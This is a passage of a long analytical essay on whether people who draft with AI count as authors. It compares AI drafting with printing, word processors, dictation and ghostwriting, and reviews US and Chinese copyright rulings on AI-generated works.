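A press and a model differ even when the model isn't random. The Thinking Machines experiment showed that engineers can make a model produce exactly the same output each time it is given the same prompt. The woman could run her prompt on such a model and get identical posts, much as a press would give her identical leaflets, but she still wouldn't know what the post said until she had read it.

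Printing houses changed texts too, which makes the contrast less sharp. Compositors made mistakes and editors such as Bussi made deliberate corrections, so an author might find words in the printed book that he had never written. But Perotti could call a text corrupt only because he could appeal to an earlier one. If a model rewrites the woman's finished draft (method C), she can similarly compare the two versions. If it expands her ten points (method D), she can check whether the sentence about nurses quitting is true and whether she believes it, but she has no original to check it against.

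Webster also overstates his case when he writes that a model "literally removes the author." That description fits the one-line prompt of method E fairly well, but not a model that tidies the woman's dictation or keeps most of the sentences she gave it. The printing-press analogy works best for the methods where the model does least, and few people doubt that she is the author of those posts anyway.

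Both machines do greatly reduce the labor needed to produce text. Lee quotes the scholar Benedetto Brugnoli, who reckoned that twenty men could print more books in a month than a hundred could once have copied in a year. By that estimate, each printer was at least 60 times as productive as a scribe, since 20 months of printers' labor produced more books than 1,200 months of scribes' labor. Stafiniak reports a large increase in his own output with Claude.

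Cheapness was also what most early critics complained about. Filippo wrote that printers flooded the market with whatever would sell, and LessWrong's moderators make a similar complaint about AI-written posts. The analogy is quite good here, but it gives defenders of AI drafting only limited comfort, because the same flood of print that gave Bussi hope that even the poor could own a library also brought the bad Ovid.

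### Print and the modern idea of the author

Defenders can draw a better argument from the same history than the claim that a model is like a press. They can say that printing, and the law that grew up around it, helped create the modern idea of an author. If that idea depended on how people made and sold books, it may change again now that people make texts differently. McCray supports this in general terms when he writes that the activities we think separate thinking from computation, such as writing and reading, are "constantly in flux."

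There is decent evidence for the historical part of the analogy. Webster, who rejects the usual analogy, agrees that the modern author emerged with print, and dates the change to Venice and the partnership between the printer Aldus Manutius and the writer Pietro Bembo. Eisenstein notes that would-be authors came to depend on publishers' commercial judgment for their place in the literary world. With print, a person could be an author by trade, and their name could sell books to strangers.

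The law took much longer to adapt, and printers benefited before authors did. In 1469 Venice gave the printer Johannes of Speyer a monopoly on printing in the city, a forerunner of copyright that lapsed when he died. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, Venice granted no further privileges of this kind for seventeen years and never again gave a printer such wide protection. Rye's account starts in 1710 with Britain's Statute of Anne, the first copyright law, which recognized authors as the main beneficiaries of their work.

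But there were authors before printing. Rye describes a medieval scheme of four kinds of book-maker. A *scriptor* copied other people's words, a *compilator* arranged them, a *commentator* added explanations, and an *auctor* wrote mainly his own words and used other people's for support. Rye thinks this scheme helps his case because it separates the mechanical work of copying from the creative work of authorship. It does, but the model that writes his prose is not a *scriptor*, because it isn't copying anything he wrote. Rye is the *auctor* of his handwritten synopses, but his critics dispute whether he is the *auctor* of the finished novel.

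The modern author is usually a text's composer, originator, guarantor and legal owner all at once. People combined these roles over several centuries under particular conditions, and the revised argument supports the modest conclusion that people could also separate them. They might one day use "author" for someone who directs and approves a text without composing it. Critics who say the word can't be used that way are ignoring its history.

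The idea of authorship can change, but it hasn't necessarily changed yet, and the history of print doesn't determine how it should change. Printing tied a text more closely to one named person, whereas AI drafting might loosen that tie. As in Venice, the first people to gain from new rules could be the owners of the machines rather than the people who write with them.

Some of what readers want from an author may hardly change, such as knowing whom to blame for errors. Perotti knew in 1471 which editor to blame for a bad text. Someone who misses the last bus because the woman's post gave the wrong time will also want to know whom to blame, whether or not people still call her its author.

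## Ghostwriters, dictation and word processors as comparisons

A printing press reproduces a text after the writer has finished it. Word processors, dictation and ghostwriters are closer comparisons for AI drafting because they help while someone is still deciding what to say and how to say it. For each, it is useful to ask who chooses the words, who knows about the help, and what readers expect from that kind of text. People on both sides of the debate also cite a much older complaint about writing itself.

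### Plato's complaint about writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as a remedy for memory and wisdom. Thamus objects that people who rely on writing will neglect their memories and seem wise without understanding. Alexander and Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI writing debate is eerily similar*, see the same dispute in the debate over AI prose. They write that a model can help someone with knowledge and judgment to organize and test ideas, but that people who use it as a substitute for those abilities can get fluent text with no understanding behind it.

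Socrates then adds his own complaint, that written words are like figures in a painting, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A text gives the same answer every time, and when someone attacks it unfairly it needs its "father", the author, to defend it.

Thamus and the critics of AI drafting both worry about people who seem to understand more than they do. But a text that a person composed has an author who can defend it. If the woman typed her night-bus post herself, she can answer questions about it, but if she pasted in a model's reply, she may know nothing beyond what it contains. Similarly, according to Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs*, we expect academics themselves, and "not just their editors or machines," to be able to respond to criticism, sometimes by changing their minds.

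A reader could paste the post into a chatbot and ask why nurses would quit. The reader would get a reason, perhaps a good one, but it wouldn't be the woman's reason for saying so. This weakens the defense that chatbots resolve Plato's complaint because they can answer questions.

### Word processors

Early critics of the word processor mostly feared that it made writing too easy. *Track Changes* (Kirschenbaum, 2016) is a history of how literary writers adopted it. Between 40 and 50 percent of American authors were using a word processor by 1984, according to a review of the book in The New Republic. That year, Gore Vidal complained that word processing was "erasing" literature. John Updike told a conference at MIT in 1988 that it made perfect typing "almost too easy." The novelist Gish Jen remembered colleagues at the Iowa Writers' Workshop in the 1980s who added needless pencil marks to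 their printouts to make the pages look less automated.

Those writers were hiding their use of a machine, as some people now hide their use of AI. But they had chosen every word themselves, so a reader who caught them would have learned only why the pages were so clean. A word processor of that period stored, moved and deleted words, and it mainly changed how much effort revising took. The scholar Hannah Sullivan, quoted in a review in The New Atlantis, thinks it reduced that effort to nearly zero.

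The poet Louis Simpson came closest to today's objections. He warned that the word processor "enables you to think you are writing when you are not," because a poet might be producing only notes or an outline. Simpson's poet could at least see that the text on the screen was still an outline, but in method D the model expands the woman's ten points into something that looks like a finished post.

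Kirschenbaum admits he couldn't generalize about what word processing did to prose. Whenever he was tempted to say that it made books longer, sentences shorter or authors more prolific, he found a writer who suggested the opposite. That is roughly what one would expect if the writers were still choosing the words. By contrast, Nick Laing complains on the EA Forum that AI prose all sounds the same.

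The novelist Stanley Elkin, whose multiple sclerosis made it hard to hold a pen or press typewriter keys, called the arrival of his first word processor "the most important day of my literary life." Like Elkin, James Miller needed a machine to keep writing. Elkin used his only for the physical work of writing, while Miller also relies on AI for some of the composing.

### Dictation, until the software rewrites

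Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* (1883) is commonly thought to be the first typewritten book, but Twain dictated it to an assistant. In dictation, the speaker chooses the words and someone else records them, so readers lose nothing by not knowing about the typist.

Human typists sometimes did more than record. The writer Wendell Berry said in 1987 that his wife, who typed his work, was his best critic and sometimes understood better than he did what ought to be said. He described how she put small checks in the margin beside things that were wrong. A check marks a sentence that needs work but leaves the rewriting to the writer.

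Newer dictation software edits the speaker's words as well as transcribing them. *How AI Dictation Is Changing Student Writing and Classroom Assessment* (Ross, 2026) describes Wispr Flow, a program that removes filler words, corrects grammar and restructures sentences to produce polished prose. Google added a similar function to its Gemini app for Mac computers in July 2026. Both appeal to people who want to save time, since the average person speaks about 150 words a minute and types about 50.

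Here is how method B, dictation that a model tidies, can turn into method C, a full rewrite. Suppose the woman talks into her phone:

- **Spoken:** "So if they cut the night bus, um, the last one's at twenty to eleven, and shifts finish at eleven. A couple of the nurses told me they might, well, they might start looking elsewhere."
- **Tidied:** "If they cut the night bus, the last one's at twenty to eleven, and shifts finish at eleven. A couple of the nurses told me they might start looking elsewhere."
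- **Rewritten:** "With the last bus leaving twenty minutes before hospital shifts end, cutting the night service will drive nurses out of their jobs."

She said every word of the tidied version. The rewritten version is smoother, but it omits "a couple," "told me" and "might," so readers can't tell that she heard this from two people who hadn't made up their minds. She still supplied the idea, but the program chose some of the words. She may also find the change harder to notice than if she had typed a draft, because she has nothing to compare it with unless she kept the recording.

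Ross thinks students can own the ideas and analysis in an essay even if AI improves its organization and fluency, and that teachers should first ask what the assignment was meant to assess. That is sensible if it was meant to assess analysis. But Ross also says he is appalled by his own speaking when he rewatches his conference talks, and concludes that very few people should write the way they talk. If speech is that far from good prose, a program that turns speech into good prose must be doing a lot of the writing. LessWrong's exemption for dictated posts accordingly covers only transcripts with light editing.

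In a March 2026 letter in *Scientific American*, the magazine's editor confesses that an AI transcribed a rambling dictation and assembled it into the letter. "It provided the form; I provided the soul," the editor writes. The editor insists that the AI created no new ideas, but then reveals that after the first draft the AI offered to add a data point about AI's growth in the field. The editor agreed, and also told the AI to write the paragraph explaining the addition. The AI was now supplying material as well as wording, in this case figures from a study by the publisher Wiley, in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 57 to 84 percent in a year.

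The letter also says that AI tools are improving at a "logarithmic pace." Logarithmic growth slows down, so this is close to the opposite of the intended meaning. Readers could attribute the error to the speaker in a plain transcript, but here they can't tell whether the editor said it or the AI wrote it.

### The parity argument

The same letter asks whether anyone would have minded if an intern had drafted it from the editor's instructions. Some might call that lazy, the editor thinks, but it wouldn't provoke the same offense. This is a version of the parity argument, which compares the model with a ghostwriter, someone who by agreement composes a text that another person signs:

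1. A person may sign a text that a hired writer composed.
2. A model is like a hired writer in the respects that matter.
3. So a person may sign a text that a model composed.

Dawn Drescher compared AI writing to human ghostwriting in a May 2026 comment on Tremlett and Francis's policy for the EA Forum. She wrote that busy top researchers commonly talk a subject through with junior colleagues, who then turn the conversation into a readable article. She allowed that there may be reasons for or against disclosing ghostwriting, but she didn't see why an AI ghost "deserves more attention than human ghostwriting."

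This only shows that the two cases should be treated alike, and a critic can accept that and condemn both. Laing does so in the same thread, where he calls human ghostwriting "ethically wrong too." He thinks that, even leaving plagiarism aside, it would be dishonest for a writer to take half the words of a post from a research assistant without saying whose they were.

The argument reached a much larger audience in August 2026, when the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticized the US Treasury Secretary in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed. The AI detector Pangram rated the text as 100 percent AI. According to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, Druckenmiller denied that AI had written all of it and said he had rejected many of its suggestions, but he saw nothing wrong with using it. "My name is on the piece. It's my message,"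 he said. The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended him, saying that the argument was Druckenmiller's own and that nobody could doubt it was his genuine opinion.

Druckenmiller also said he uses AI for writing for the same reason he uses a calculator for math. The columnist Spiers, in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, calls this a bad analogy because AI isn't better at writing than people are, and because op-ed readers want the opinion of a specific human. Another problem is that a sum has one right answer, so it doesn't matter who or what works it out, whereas a criticism of the Treasury can be worded in many ways that don't all make the same claims.

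Spiers also says that AI can't reason, which is hard to believe now that AI programs settle open problems in mathematics. Her point about wanting a specific person's opinion doesn't depend on that claim, but the point also slightly helps Druckenmiller's case. She thinks the column was interesting only because he is a prominent investor and the secretary's former mentor. If so, readers mainly wanted to know that he held this view, and his endorsement was enough to show that he did.

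### What readers know about ghostwriters

The usual reply to the parity argument is that audiences already know about ghostwritten speeches. A president who reads out a speechwriter's sentences misleads hardly anyone, but a reader of a forum post normally assumes that the person whose name is on it wrote it. The answers to the three questions vary a good deal from one kind of text to another:

| Text | Who usually chooses the words | Who knows if there is a ghost | What readers expect |
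|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Speechwriters | Most listeners | The speaker means it |
| Celebrity memoir | Often a ghostwriter | Publisher, and readers who check the acknowledgments | True stories about that person |
| Executive's op-ed | Often staff or consultants | Perhaps the editor and some readers | The signer's real opinion |
| Student essay | The student | Student and ghost | The student's own work |
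| Journal article | The listed authors | Those involved | Credit for every substantial contributor |
| Forum post | The poster | The poster, unless there is a label | Usually the poster's own words |

The op-ed is the hardest of these to classify. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) reports that junior staffers and public relations firms have long written op-eds for well-known people without disclosure. The journalist Richard Tofel, quoted in Kennedy's *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026), thinks readers roughly understand this, so disclosure matters less for op-eds, even when the ghostwriter is an AI. He thinks editors still have to find out who or what wrote the piece and make sure the signer stands behind every word.

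Kennedy is inclined to disagree and would make executives disclose a ghostwriter of either kind. He thinks disclosure would weaken their arguments, and that it should "if they can't bother to write it themselves." His disagreement with Tofel depends partly on what op-ed readers assume, and neither offers evidence about that. Kennedy accepts uncredited speechwriting because the speaker has to deliver the speech and will probably engage with it more closely than with an op-ed. This is a reason to expect speakers to endorse what they say more fully, although many people have read out a speech without thinking much about it.

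He also recalls Joe Biden's campaign for the 1988 presidential nomination. Nobody minded that Biden used his speechwriters' words, but when he used those of the British politician Neil Kinnock, the charge of plagiarism drove him out of the race. Biden hadn't composed the words in either case, but his speechwriters had agreed to the arrangement and listeners knew about it. Neither was true of Kinnock's words. Some of Kinnock's lines also described his own family's history, which didn't match Biden's.

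Ghostwriting has never been fully accepted, even for speeches. *Ghostwritten speeches*, an article on rhetoric, describes a long-standing controversy over the practice among scholars of speech, much of it about ethics. In 2023, when the actress Millie Bobby Brown published a novel written with a ghostwriter, one reader told her that she should be ashamed and that the ghostwriter's name belonged on the cover.

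Disclosing the help doesn't always satisfy readers either. In *What if I told you the ‘AI slop’ debate*, Anderson (2026) recounts how Vanderbilt University emailed its students in February 2023 about a fatal shooting at Michigan State. The university noted in small type at the bottom that the message paraphrased ChatGPT. Students objected immediately, and one senior saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community. Their complaint was about an apparent lack of thought rather than deception, since the university had disclosed the AI. People expect whoever sends a message of sympathy to have spent time thinking about the event, and the students learned from the small type that perhaps nobody had.

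### What a human ghost understands, agrees to and costs

Other replies to the parity argument point to differences between human and AI ghostwriters. A human ghostwriter understands what the client is claiming, and can ask where a story came from or refuse to write it. Drescher's own example relies on this understanding, since she specifies junior researchers with a good grasp of the subject.

A model in 2026 may well have more information about bond markets than most hired writers, so knowledge of the client now separates the two more than knowledge of the subject. A ghostwriter who has interviewed someone for weeks knows which stories that person told and how confidently. A one-line prompt gives a model none of this, but people can give it more. Fortune (2026) describes a ghostwriter, Johnson-Igra, who builds what he calls a "second brain" for each executive he works for. He loads it with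 the executive's interviews, past writing and notes, connects it to a language model that can start a draft, and sells the system to the client. The ghostwriter supplies the understanding in advance and the model does at least some of the composing, so it is hard to say that using one is acceptable and using the other isn't.

Human ghostwriters don't reliably prevent false testimony. Anderson mentions that Kristi Noem, the former Homeland Security Secretary, blamed her ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir indicating she had met the North Korean dictator Kim Jong Un. Critics fear this kind of invented experience from models, yet it got past both the ghostwriter and Noem, who certainly knew whether the meeting had happened. The physician David Agus likewise blamed his ghostwriter for plagiarism in his popular science books. A ghostwriter typically signs a warranty that the text is original,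 so a client has someone to complain to, but the woman with the night-bus post has no such contract with her model.

The critics' argument from consent is weaker. A client who took credit without the ghostwriter's agreement would wrong the ghostwriter. If a model has no interests, the woman wrongs nobody in this way by signing its text, except perhaps the people whose work trained it. Readers may have a complaint whether or not the ghostwriter agreed.

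Cost may matter more than either. The earliest use of "ghostwriting" that Anderson found, in a 1908 Nebraska newspaper, describes a writer who earned $5,000 for helping a high-society woman with a book. Top ghostwriters now charge in the mid-six figures, and Prince Harry's reportedly received $1 million. At those prices, ghostwriters mostly worked for people whom readers already suspected of using one, and readers could safely assume that a stranger had written his own post about a bus. Free chatbots make that assumption unsafe. A reader who trusts every byline misjudges 0.2 percent of posts if one in 500 is ghostwritten, but a third of them if one in three is.

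Defenders of AI writing can fairly reply that ghostwriting favored the rich. Whoopi Goldberg says in her ghostwritten book that she had meant to write it herself but couldn't quite manage it, and she could afford help that few others could. It would be odd to excuse her and condemn a nurse who uses a chatbot for the same reason. This is a reason to apply the same rule to both, but the rule could be that both should disclose the help.

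### Ghost authorship in universities and journals

Some institutions rejected human ghostwriters long before AI. Universities treat a bought essay as cheating even if the ghostwriter agrees and every sentence is true, because the essay is supposed to show what the student can do. The University of Southern California, where Anderson teaches, applies the same rule to AI, telling students never to present content created by others, "including generative AI," as their own. In this case, treating AI like a human ghostwriter counts against using it to draft.

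Medical and other academic journals condemn ghost authorship, which Anwar (2026) defines as a substantial contribution to a publication by someone who is uncredited and often paid. Drug companies have paid writers to draft favorable articles and then found academics to sign them, which hid the writer's role and the company's interest in the results.

Anwar would let authors use a model to polish their grammar without disclosure, but he would require disclosure and human checking if a model generates a discussion section or a complete draft from notes. He calls the failure to disclose such drafting "the new ghost authorship." Homolak (2023), in *We do not stand a ghost of a chance of detecting plagiarism*, credits the idea to a Dr. Khalifa, who had already suggested in a letter that ChatGPT could take the role of an anonymous contributor.

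The label doesn't fit perfectly, because a ghost author is an author whom the byline leaves out, and journals deny that a model can be an author, so it isn't clear who is missing. A drug company's hidden interest also has no obvious counterpart when a researcher uses a chatbot to write up honest results. But a byline can also mislead by overstating what the signer did. If readers assume that a researcher worked out the discussion section when a model did, they are wrong about the researcher, whether or not the model counts as an author. The editor of *Ethics*, whose guidelines Daily Nous published, avoids the question of what a model is. He would have authors put borrowed AI text in quotation marks, as they would text taken from a person.

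Disclosing the use of a model doesn't spread responsibility for a text the way naming a human ghostwriter can. Under the norms in *AI and authorship*, the human authors alone are accountable for everything, including what the model generated. Anwar accordingly proposes a "humanity test," under which authors must be able to verify, reproduce and answer for AI-generated material. One commenter asked how anyone could reproduce it when the same prompt gives different output each time. That objection applies to the wording, but Anwar also explains the test as being able to defend a section's core claims and trace its sources, which an author can do even if the output varies.

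### Why the kind of text matters

Defenders of the parity argument cite the president's speech, critics cite the student essay, and each side is right about its own case. But neither side can apply its verdict to a forum post without asking what the post's readers expect.

The visual arts faced a similar question in the nineteenth century. Anderson describes a sculptor who went to court to deny that an assistant, whom the press called a "ghost," had completed his works. The judge held that an artist could honestly accept some mechanical help, but that too much was dishonest. The judge also had the sculptor make a bust on the spot to prove his skill, though this could not show that he had made the disputed works. Studio assistants were normal, so the case depended on how much help people thought a sculptor could have and still put his name on the work.

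Conventions can differ even within one kind of text. In the same month that the *Journal* defended Druckenmiller, the *Financial Times* added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann saying that he had used AI to condense a longer draft, a use of AI that its code prohibits. Only Hausmann's column was corrected, though he had apparently started from more of his own prose than Druckenmiller had. Conventions can also be bad. Even if every doctor knew that companies paid for ghostwritten drug studies, the studies would mislead patients who didn't know just as much.

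Views on what help a writer may use also change. A commenter on Anwar's article cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of more than 5,000 researchers. In it, 65 percent thought it acceptable to have AI write the first draft of a paper, though only 8 percent had done it. Most of those who approved wanted authors to disclose the use of AI. Toby Tremlett writes on the EA Forum that readers may one day prefer to know that an AI has checked a post before they read it.

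If readers came to assume that a model had drafted most posts, the woman's silence about her method would mislead far fewer of them. She would then be in much the same position as a president with a speechwriter. Readers like Laing, who come to the forum to hear from her directly, would still be disappointed and would have a harder time finding posts that people wrote themselves.

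## How much control a prompt gives over the words, and copyright law's answer

A typist and a ghostwriter both put someone else's ideas on paper, but a typist's client has already chosen the words. Control over the wording is therefore a reasonable way to distinguish a tool from another writer. The model is closer to a typist if the woman's instructions determine what her night-bus post says, and closer to a ghostwriter if they leave most of it open.

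Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words or images in a work, but not the ideas behind it. Lawyers have argued about this line for more than a century. US courts generally treat the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression." They require only a little creativity, but hard work alone is not enough.

The U.S. Copyright Office applied these rules to AI in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give people enough control to make them authors of the output.

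### The comparison with commissioning

The Office relied mainly on cases about people who hire someone else to make a work. In one, a nonprofit conceived of a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but an appeals court held that these were only ideas. In another, a man who had a printer combine several maps was the author because he directed the job in specific detail and the printer didn't change the substance of what he wanted. That court added that the hired person's part must be "rote or mechanical transcription." The woman who dictates her post for a model to punctuate (method B) would probably pass this test.

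The Office thinks a prompt is more like the instructions for the sculpture. It asked Google's Gemini for a photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The picture had the cat and the pipe but not the highly detailed wood the Office had also asked for. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

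In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times is "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. One commenter compared the process to a painter who keeps dabbing paint on a canvas until it matches his vision. That comparison works only if each attempt builds on the last, as when a painter keeps the parts that already look right, and a new prompt may change everything.

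Making the model give the same output every time wouldn't help much either, because the Copyright Office says the issue is how much control a person has, not whether they can predict the outcome.

### Sarony's photograph and Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen won a state art competition in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. The Copyright Office refused to register it on the terms he wanted, and he sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, he compares his use of AI to using a camera.

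He relies on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The lithographic company argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no human author. The Court held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, was the author because he had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies, light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted.

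Allen says he entered prompts at least 624 times, describing things like the subject, tone, colors, composition and style. Midjourney produced four images each time. He eventually chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that an author may use a machine. But it argues that Sarony decided what would be visible in his picture, while Allen supplied ideas that could have led to many different pictures. One of its examples is the twelve images Midjourney made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher." They all show green ceramic owls, but the shapes, shades and eyes differ. Allen didn't claim to have specified how many people would appear in his picture, or where the light would come from.

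The camera comparison is better than this reply suggests. Photographers don't control everything in their pictures, and some take hundreds of frames and keep one. Allen also cites a law review article claiming that assistants staged the scene and operated the camera for Sarony. The government calls this irrelevant because the Court didn't consider it. That may be legally right, but if the article is correct, Sarony is a poor example of someone in full control.

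Still, a photographer's choice of angle, place and exposure shapes every frame, including the ones he throws away. Courts also protect only what the photographer contributed. In a 2013 case about a photo of a father carrying his daughter, the copyright didn't cover the piggyback pose, their clothing or the church behind them. The photography analogy might therefore give Allen a claim to parts of his picture, but not automatically to the whole. Nobody outside his team can check which parts, because he refused to disclose his prompts, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

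Allen's second argument resembles the endorsement defense of AI drafting. In a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings, a court remarked that a clap of thunder might make a copyist's hand slip, and that he could then "adopt" the accidental variation and copyright it. Allen argues that he can adopt what Midjourney produced in the same way. The government replies that the copyist was adopting his own slip, not another's work. I think the government's reading is better, since approving a model's sentence doesn't make it something the woman wrote by accident. Allen concedes that picking out a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

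### Prompts that contain the words

The Office's evidence about prompts comes mostly from images. This matters when applying it to prose, because a prompt can only describe a picture but can contain the exact words of a post. If the woman types "change 'will' back to 'may' in the second paragraph," a model will normally make that change. She has chosen the word just as if she had typed it into the post, and the model's part is about as mechanical as the printer's was with the maps.

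The Copyright Office's own example of a prompt is a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. It leaves almost everything to the model, including the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line, whereas the previous prompt left the model almost nothing to decide.

The point about re-rolling also fits some ways of writing better than others. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that nothing in the record indicates that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and it sets aside newer models that can edit an image step by step. In an ordinary chat about a post, the model receives the earlier drafts and corrections along with the new request, so spending an hour correcting one draft is different from running a one-line prompt eight times.

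*Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works*, a law firm article on Mondaq, objects that the Office doesn't fully explain why highly detailed prompts combined with extensive refinement would give a person too little influence over the output. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had told the Office that a person should count as the author of an output if her instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect her original conception.

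The Copyright Office accepts that tools for changing chosen parts of an output can, unlike prompts alone, let a user control individual elements, and it mentions a ChatGPT feature for highlighting and revising passages. It would judge each case separately. In *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), the law professor Edward Lee expects the Office to become more willing to register partly AI-generated works as the tools improve, because it keeps tying its view to "current technology." The Office also says users' control could decrease, because some programs rewrite a prompt before acting on it.

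### What the woman would own under methods A to E

People can use AI in several ways without losing copyright in their own work. Writer Beware's *Generative AI and Copyrightability* (2025) suggests that, for writers, the safe uses might include brainstorming, refining a plot, help with editing, and speech-to-text. The Office also protects three kinds of human contribution to a text or picture that a model partly made:

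- **Human work that remains perceptible.** The Office registered an image that an artist had made by giving a model her own drawing, because the drawing's outlines were still plain to see. It refused one in which a model had redone a photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the photograph no longer clearly showed.
- **Creative selection and arrangement.** The author of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* could claim her text and the way she arranged it with Midjourney's pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Choosing a single output doesn't count, and arranging two or three items usually doesn't either.
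- **Creative changes.** Someone who edits a model's output enough can own the edits, but not the material underneath.

Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim. The Office says it has granted thousands of registrations for works made using AI. It would also have considered registering Allen's edits, but he wanted to register the whole image.

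Nobody has asked a court about a post like the woman's, but the Office's principles suggest these results:

| Method | What she would probably own in the US |
|---|---|
| A: types, spell-checks | The whole post |
| B: dictates, model tidies | The whole post |
| C: writes, model rewrites | Whatever wording and structure of hers readers can still recognize |
| D: ten points, model expands, she edits | Her edits, any of her phrases that survive, and perhaps her arrangement |
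| E: one-line prompt, pastes | Nothing |

The answer for method C depends on how much of her wording survives. A rewrite that keeps most of her sentences is like the drawing, and one that replaces them all is more like the restyled photograph. In D, her points may give her less protection than she expects, because nobody can own a fact such as the time of the last bus. If another website copied the post she made by method E, she would probably have no copyright claim against it.

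### The courts, and a more generous ruling in Beijing

The best-known American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, began when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture that he said his program, the Creativity Machine, had made by itself. He listed the program as the sole author and himself only as the owner (Sterne Kessler, *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*). A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Under the ruling a model can't be an author, but the question of what a person can claim by prompting one remains unsettled.

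Allen's case does raise that question and appears to be undecided. He asked for judgment in his favor on August 25, 2025, according to Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, and the government filed its reply and its own motion in January 2026. The government argues that even if he wins, the judge can only send the application back for the Office to reconsider.

A newer dispute involves much less prompting. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports on a legal fight over who, if anyone, owns Tung Tung Sahur, a popular cartoon character whose creator used seven prompts.

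The Beijing Internet Court ruled more favorably for a user in *Li v. Liu*, a 2023 case about an image made with the generator Stable Diffusion. It also required an author to be human, but it held that the user was the author because he had selected more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments, and the picture reflected his "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

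Allen entered several times as many prompts as the user in the Beijing case, so the number of prompts can't explain the different outcomes. The Beijing court asked whether the user's choices showed in the picture, while the US Copyright Office asks whether the user controlled how the machine carried them out. The Chinese test would probably help the woman in D, whose points and corrections shape the whole post, but E would still be a weak case because the user made hardly any choices.

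### How much a choice among drafts specifies

A rough calculation can illustrate why choosing a draft gives so little control. It is only an illustration, and the Office doesn't use it. A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If the woman has a model write eight equally likely drafts and posts the best one, her choice supplies

$$\log_2 8 = 3 \text{ bits}.$$

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in the early 1950s that English carries very roughly one bit of information per letter, because readers can guess much of a text from what came before. Her 800-word post has about 4,000 letters, so it carries about 4,000 bits. Choosing among the drafts determines less than a thousandth of them.

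Making many more attempts adds little. At four images per prompt, Allen's 624 prompts would have given him 2,496 images, and picking one of those supplies about 11 bits. Building on earlier choices adds more. If the woman picks the best of eight drafts, asks for eight variations on it, and does this for ten rounds, she supplies up to 30 bits. If she starts from scratch each round and then picks one of the 80 drafts, she supplies about 6 bits.

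Her prompt usually matters far more than her selections. Ten points of 15 words each contain around 750 bits by Shannon's estimate, nearly a fifth of the information in the post if all of it survives into the final text.

Bits measure how much of a text someone specified, not how good the choices were. A string of random letters carries more bits than a sensible sentence of the same length. Changing "will" to "may" takes about one bit if both words were equally likely, and it can turn a false claim about nurses into a true one. Choosing the one draft in eight that gets the argument right might take years of experience on a hospital ward, but it still counts as 3 bits.

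### Why copyright is a poor guide to credit

Copyright generally protects the composer of a text rather than the originator of its ideas. A friend who thought up the woman's ten points would deserve some credit but own none of the post, because copyright doesn't cover ideas. If the woman wrote a dull post herself, it would get full protection, since the Supreme Court requires only a creative spark, "no matter how crude, humble or obvious." The Copyright Office doesn't judge artistic merit either, so Allen's prize doesn't help his claim.

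Copyright law also gives no weight to some of the judgment that Cao thinks authorship depends on. Someone who rejects three drafts and reorders the fourth may own the copyright in the new arrangement, but rejecting the earlier drafts gives her no rights.

Ownership also depends on contracts. A celebrity can own a memoir without writing a word of it, because a human ghostwriter has a copyright to sign over. A model has no copyright to transfer, so the woman can't get one from it, even if she contributed far more to her post than the celebrity did to the memoir.

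Governments also design copyright partly to encourage people to make new works. The U.S. Copyright Office opposes extra protection for AI output partly because it fears that a flood of such material would drown out human authors. Britain has had a different rule since 1988. When a computer generates a work with no human author, the law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as its author. The U.S. Copyright Office considers it unclear how that rule applies to today's AI. If a British court applied it to method E, the woman could be the legal author of a post that she wouldn't own in the United States.

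## Whether the skill and the thinking stay with the writer

A writer who lets a model choose the words may give up more than the copyright in them. If composing helps people think, the woman with the night-bus post loses that help when she hands the writing over, even if nobody reads the result. If the model changes her claims while wording them, that harms both her and her readers. And if readers treat good prose as a sign of care, they can no longer rely on it once anyone can produce good prose with little effort, even if she thought hard about her post.

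### Writing as a way of thinking

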